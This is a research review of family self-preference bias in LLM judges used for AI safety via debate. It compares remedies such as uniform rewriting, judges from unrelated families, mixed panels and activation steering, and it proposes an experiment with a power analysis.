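The simplest protection against family preference is to choose a judge unrelated to either debater, or to use copies of one model on both sides so that any bonus for the judge's own family cancels out. Kenton and colleagues took the second approach, and peak accuracy on new mathematics problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic. But if organisers want debaters from different developers, the best judge they can get may be related to one of them, and they then need a remedy that does more good than harm.

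### How much is there to gain?

When the organisers assign sides at random, a judge's preference for its own family lowers average accuracy only slightly. Suppose a neutral judge would pick the right answer in 75% of debates, and a biased judge raises the chance that a debater from its own family wins an even contest from 50% to 55%. The biased judge's accuracy is 78.6% when that debater defends the right answer and 71.1% when it defends the wrong one. The average is 74.8%, 0.2 points below the neutral judge. A 20-point preference, near the top of the range for individual judges, would lower the average to 71.9%.

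The reason for a remedy is the gap between 78.6% and 71.1%, which distorts rankings of debaters and can influence training when the verdict is the reward. The effect on average accuracy is smaller. A rewriter that lowered average accuracy by half a point by blurring arguments would reduce it more than a typical family bonus does.

The remedies differ in what they require and what they achieve. The figures below show what researchers have tested, but they don't establish which remedy works best because they come from different tasks and measures.

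| Remedy | Effect on the bias | Effect on accuracy | Extra work | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rewriting | Self-preference scores 30–61% lower, within one family | Unknown for debates | Rewriting both sides | Text only |
| Judge from a third family | No family preference, by definition | Depends on the judge | None | A capable unrelated model |
| Mixed panel | Opposing bonuses partly cancel | Little or no gain over the best single judge | One verdict per judge | Several models |
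| Choosing on separate dimensions | 31.5% lower on average in four judges | No clear loss | Longer verdicts | Prompt only |
| Steering the judge's activations | Up to 97% of biased verdicts corrected | Many correct verdicts overturned | Building the vector | The judge's weights |
| Reasoning and scoring prompt, both orders | Unknown for self-preference | −0.5 to +11.5 points of agreement with people | Two longer verdicts | Prompt only |

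### A judge from a third family

The main risk of using a judge from a different family than the debaters is that it may be less accurate. Soumik gave five judges a plain prompt and 400 pairs of answers that people had already compared. The judges agreed with the people between 58.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 66.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the time. A difference of that size affects average accuracy far more than the typical bonus a judge gives its own family.

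Some judges hardly respond to the content at all. The Gemma judge in *Who Judges Matters*, which usually reversed its choice when the order changed, may be one of them. If a judge simply picks the first answer with probability *q*, its two verdicts name different winners with probability

reversal rate = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Gemma's rate of 78.8% corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88. A mildly biased judge would be a better choice than Gemma, even if Gemma were unrelated to both debaters.

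Models from different developers can also be similar. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) compared nine models by their responses to five test prompts. The distances between Qwen and GPT models were 0.045 to 0.065, about the same as between models within one family, while Kimi K2.5 was 0.103 to 0.145 from every other model. Five prompts are few for such a comparison, but the result is consistent with the finding of Goel and colleagues that judges give higher marks to similar models outside their own family. Organisers could check for similarity themselves by measuring the likelihood that a candidate judge assigns to each debater's text.

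### Mixed panels

A panel reduces the effect of any one judge's bias toward its own family. Suppose that two sides are equally strong, three judges vote independently, and one of them is related to debater A. That judge's vote decides the result only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so a 5-point increase in its chance of voting for A raises A's chance of winning by only 2.5 points. Adding a judge from B's family would push the result toward B, and the two biases would cancel if they were equally strong.

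The choice of judges can change many results. *Who Judges Matters* used a panel with one judge from each of four model families as a reference. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one candidate gave a different outcome from the reference panel in 18.5% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Dropping one family from the reference panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes, and using only the Qwen judge changed 22.1%.

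Family preference explains only part of these changes, because judges also differ in ability and in how much the order of the answers affects them. The balanced panel's verdicts also can't be treated as ground truth. On 266 pairs where two human annotators agreed, the panel matched them 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

Panels are much less useful against mistakes that the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer was the standard. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then *k* judges are worth

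effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

The nine judges had a correlation (φ) of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. On 51 questions, all nine judges were wrong. On two similar sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Adding judges would not help much, since five were already equivalent to 1.96 votes and no number of judges with the same correlation could exceed about 2.6.

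The comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because Kohli could identify the best judge only after seeing the right answers. Organisers of a debate on an open question would not know which judge to trust. The bonuses judges give to their own families should also cancel out better than these errors do, since judges from different families favour different debaters. A mixed panel is therefore a reasonable way to reduce favouritism, but organisers shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as nine independent opinions.

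Carro and colleagues tested panels on actual debates. The judges read a debate, discussed it for three rounds, and then gave their final answers. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven different judges, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the identical panels, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs, while the opposite happened in the mixed panels.

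The mixed judges also received different demographic personas, so the gain may not come entirely from using different models. About half the judges in every panel began with a planted false belief, which kept accuracy near 50%. Forcing three copies of Claude to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, while voting without discussion did not significantly change it. Letting judges vote separately is the safer default, especially when several come from one family.

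### Changing how the judge decides

Yang and colleagues changed the judge's task rather than the text. The judge picked the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these was the overall winner. A familiar style should have less influence on five specific comparisons than on one general impression. In four judges with strong self-preference, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Asking them to explain their reasoning before giving an ordinary verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

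Much of the average reduction in bias came from one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three must have averaged a fall of between 10% and 19%, depending on how the team calculated the overall figure. The experiment measured judges' preference for their own answers and did not isolate preference for models in the same family.

The voting rule would need to change for a debate. A debater with the wrong answer could lose on accuracy and logic but still win the debate on relevance, depth and clarity. It would make more sense for the judge to decide specific points of dispute, such as how often the village loses power, and then say which answer those findings support.

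The most successful prompt in Soumik's main comparison asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, and the judge answered it once in each order. Agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, so the gains in agreement are not evidence that the prompt made judges less sensitive to style. Organisers would still need to make the formatting uniform.

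In the same tests, Soumik recorded a tie whenever a judge changed its choice between the two orders. This rule cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on 200 pairs where one answer was clearly better but the other was superficially attractive, because it threw away correct verdicts. Debates about questions with a right answer resemble those pairs. Averaging the judge's confidence over the two orders would keep more information than calling every reversal a tie.

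Another option is to have a second model check the judge's reasoning. Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 72B as the judge and planted misleading cues in the questions, such as a claim that most people chose a particular answer. Accuracy was 80.5% without a checker and 82.4% when GPT-4o always checked. It rose to 88.4% with the checker that had worked best against each kind of cue, but choosing that checker requires knowing which bias is present. On the majority-opinion cue, Kimi K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time when it worked alone but only 40.0% when it checked Qwen's reasoning, so a model that resists a bias as a judge may still be a poor checker. None of these tests involved self-preference.

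### Steering the judge

Organisers with access to a judge's weights can try to remove the bias from its activations. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families decided which summary was better. The team built steering vectors, fixed sets of numbers added to the judge's activations as it reads. They made some by averaging the difference in activations between biased and unbiased verdicts, and others by searching for numbers that made the unbiased verdict more likely.

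The vectors corrected most of the biased verdicts but also overturned many correct ones. The last column shows the net gain in correct verdicts if each of the three kinds of case occurred 100 times.

| Method | Biased verdicts corrected | Correct votes for the rival overturned | Deserved votes for itself overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched vector, authors hidden | 97% | 50% | 47% | 0 |
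| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 23% | 87% | −13 |
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 20% | 93% | −16 |
| Searched vector, authors labelled | 23% | 83% | 78% | −138 |
| Further training on example verdicts | 49% | 8% | 11% | +30 |

The averaged vectors seem mainly to have made the judge vote against its own summary, whether or not it was the better one. In a debate with randomly assigned sides, that would replace a bias towards the debater from the judge's family with a bias against it. Further training did best at avoiding this, but Barzdukas and colleagues trained the judge on all their examples of the three kinds of verdict, so it may already have seen the test cases. A prompt reminding the judge about self-preference corrected none of the biased verdicts.

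### What have debate experiments tested?

No published debate experiment appears to have crossed judge families with debater families while holding argument quality fixed. None appears to have rewritten both sides in one neutral style and compared the verdicts before and after, either. Several experiments come close to doing one part of this.

In the seven-judge comparison by Cao and Zhao, the debaters came from only two developers and the judges did not all read the same debates. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to judges from several families, but one model argued both sides. Elasky and colleagues always paired a debater with a smaller judge from the same developer, so they could not isolate the effect of family. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) had Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 judge the same 20 debates between an AI system and strategies written by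 people. One changed verdict in 20 moves the win rate by 5 points, as much as the whole family effect.

The experiment closest to a test of rewriting altered only one side of each debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about who was guilty in four detective stories. They then regenerated one side's arguments and rebuttals with added jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated emphasis on an early piece of information. The verdicts of 369 human judges moved 8.6 points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

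This is some of the most direct evidence that presentation can decide a debate, but it probably overstates the effect of an ordinary change of style, because Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. The longer version also changed the content by adding a reason. Jargon left the planned arguments unchanged and moved verdicts by 7.2 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique. Uneven rewriting could therefore introduce a bias as large as the family preference it was supposed to remove.

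An experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests that arguments suited to the judge can be useful when both sides provide them. Their debaters wrote several versions of each argument, and a separate model picked the most persuasive. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was more accurate when GPT-4-Turbo picked the arguments than when GPT-4-Base did. Both are OpenAI models, so even closely related models can find different arguments persuasive.

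### Who should do the rewriting?

No experiment has compared rewriters from different families in a debate, so the choice must rest on inference. One advantage of a rewriter from the judge's family is that it would put both sides' arguments in a style the judge finds easy to predict. The result from Khan and colleagues slightly supports the idea that this could help the judge.

However, rewriting matters most when the judge is related to one of the debaters, and in those debates a rewriter from the judge's family is also a relative of that debater. It would probably leave its relative's text almost unchanged and reword the opponent's heavily. In the simple model of rewriting used earlier, this need not leave a larger difference in style. If the rewriter writes exactly like debater A and replaces a fraction *k* of B's style, then

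remaining difference = (1 − *k*) × (A's style − B's style)

which is the same as a neutral rewriter would leave. The danger is damage to the content. Every rewording can drop a qualification or weaken an objection, and here nearly all the rewording would happen to B. The rewriter may also share the judge's opinion and put less care into a case it disbelieves. When Mahbub and Feng had judges paraphrase their competitors' answers, harmful self-preference rose.

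A rewriter from an uninvolved family avoids these problems as far as is possible in advance. Besides checking its work claim by claim, organisers could send half the debates to a second rewriter from another family and see whether either rewriter consistently helps a particular debater.

### A test of uniform rewriting

A direct test would extend the design of *Who Judges Matters* to debates, using four model families and 194 questions with known answers. Each of the six pairs of families would debate every question twice, switching answers the second time, which gives 2,328 debates. A model from a fifth family would then rewrite each debate to produce a second version. One judge from each of the four original families would read both versions with the sides in both orders, giving 37,248 verdicts. The debaters should write each round simultaneously, as they did for Carro and colleagues, because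 the order of the sides can't be reversed if one speech rebuts the other.

For each version, the researchers would measure:

- the family lift
- how often judges recognise their own family's side when a separate prompt asks them
- the difference in likelihood between text from the judge's family and other text
- accuracy, both when the judge's relative defends the right answer and when it defends the wrong one
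- how often judges change their choice when the order changes

The last measure is needed because a judge can look less biased just by being less decisive when reversals count as ties. If rewriting raised the reversal rate from the 55.4% in *Who Judges Matters* to 70% and left the remaining verdicts as biased as before, the lift would fall by a third even though no judge had become fairer.

| Family lift | Accuracy of unrelated judges | Reversals | Likely explanation |
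|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | Rewriting removed some favouritism |
| Falls | Falls | Steady or higher | Rewriting damaged the arguments |
| Falls | Steady | Higher | Judges became less decisive |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | The bias comes from content, or too much style remained |

### How many questions would the test need?

The earlier results give a rough idea of the test's power. The 95% confidence interval around the lift of 0.067 spans about 3.92 standard errors, so

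standard error = (0.084 − 0.053) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.008

If the original and rewritten versions were independent experiments of this size, the standard error of the difference between their lifts would be

√(0.008² + 0.008²) ≈ 0.011

If rewriting halves the lift, from 0.067 to about 0.034, the change would be three standard errors, and a test at the 5% level would detect it about 85% of the time. Using the same debates in both versions should raise that rate, because a question that produces a large lift in one version will often do so in the other.

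Smaller effects would be easy to miss. The test would detect a reduction of 31.5%, the average that Yang and colleagues achieved, a little less than half the time. It would also provide little information about individual families. Llama's lift was only 0.034, and halving it would change it by less than one standard error.

Using fewer questions quickly weakens the test. Verdicts on the same question tend to be correlated, so adding judges can't make up for the missing questions. Cutting the number of questions by some factor raises the standard error by the square root of that factor. With 50 questions instead of 194, the standard error would roughly double. The halved lift would then be only 1.5 standard errors away, and the test would detect it about a third of the time.

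Longer debates cause the same problem if the budget is fixed. If each debate costs four times as much to write, rewrite and judge, the budget covers about 48 questions. Length may also shrink the effect. If more rounds make it clearer which side is right, fewer debates are close enough for a family bonus to change the verdict, so the lift falls even if the judge's preference is unchanged. A long transcript also gives the rewriter more chances to damage an argument, which adds differences between the two versions that are unrelated to authorship. Debates with two or three short turns per side would be the best starting point.
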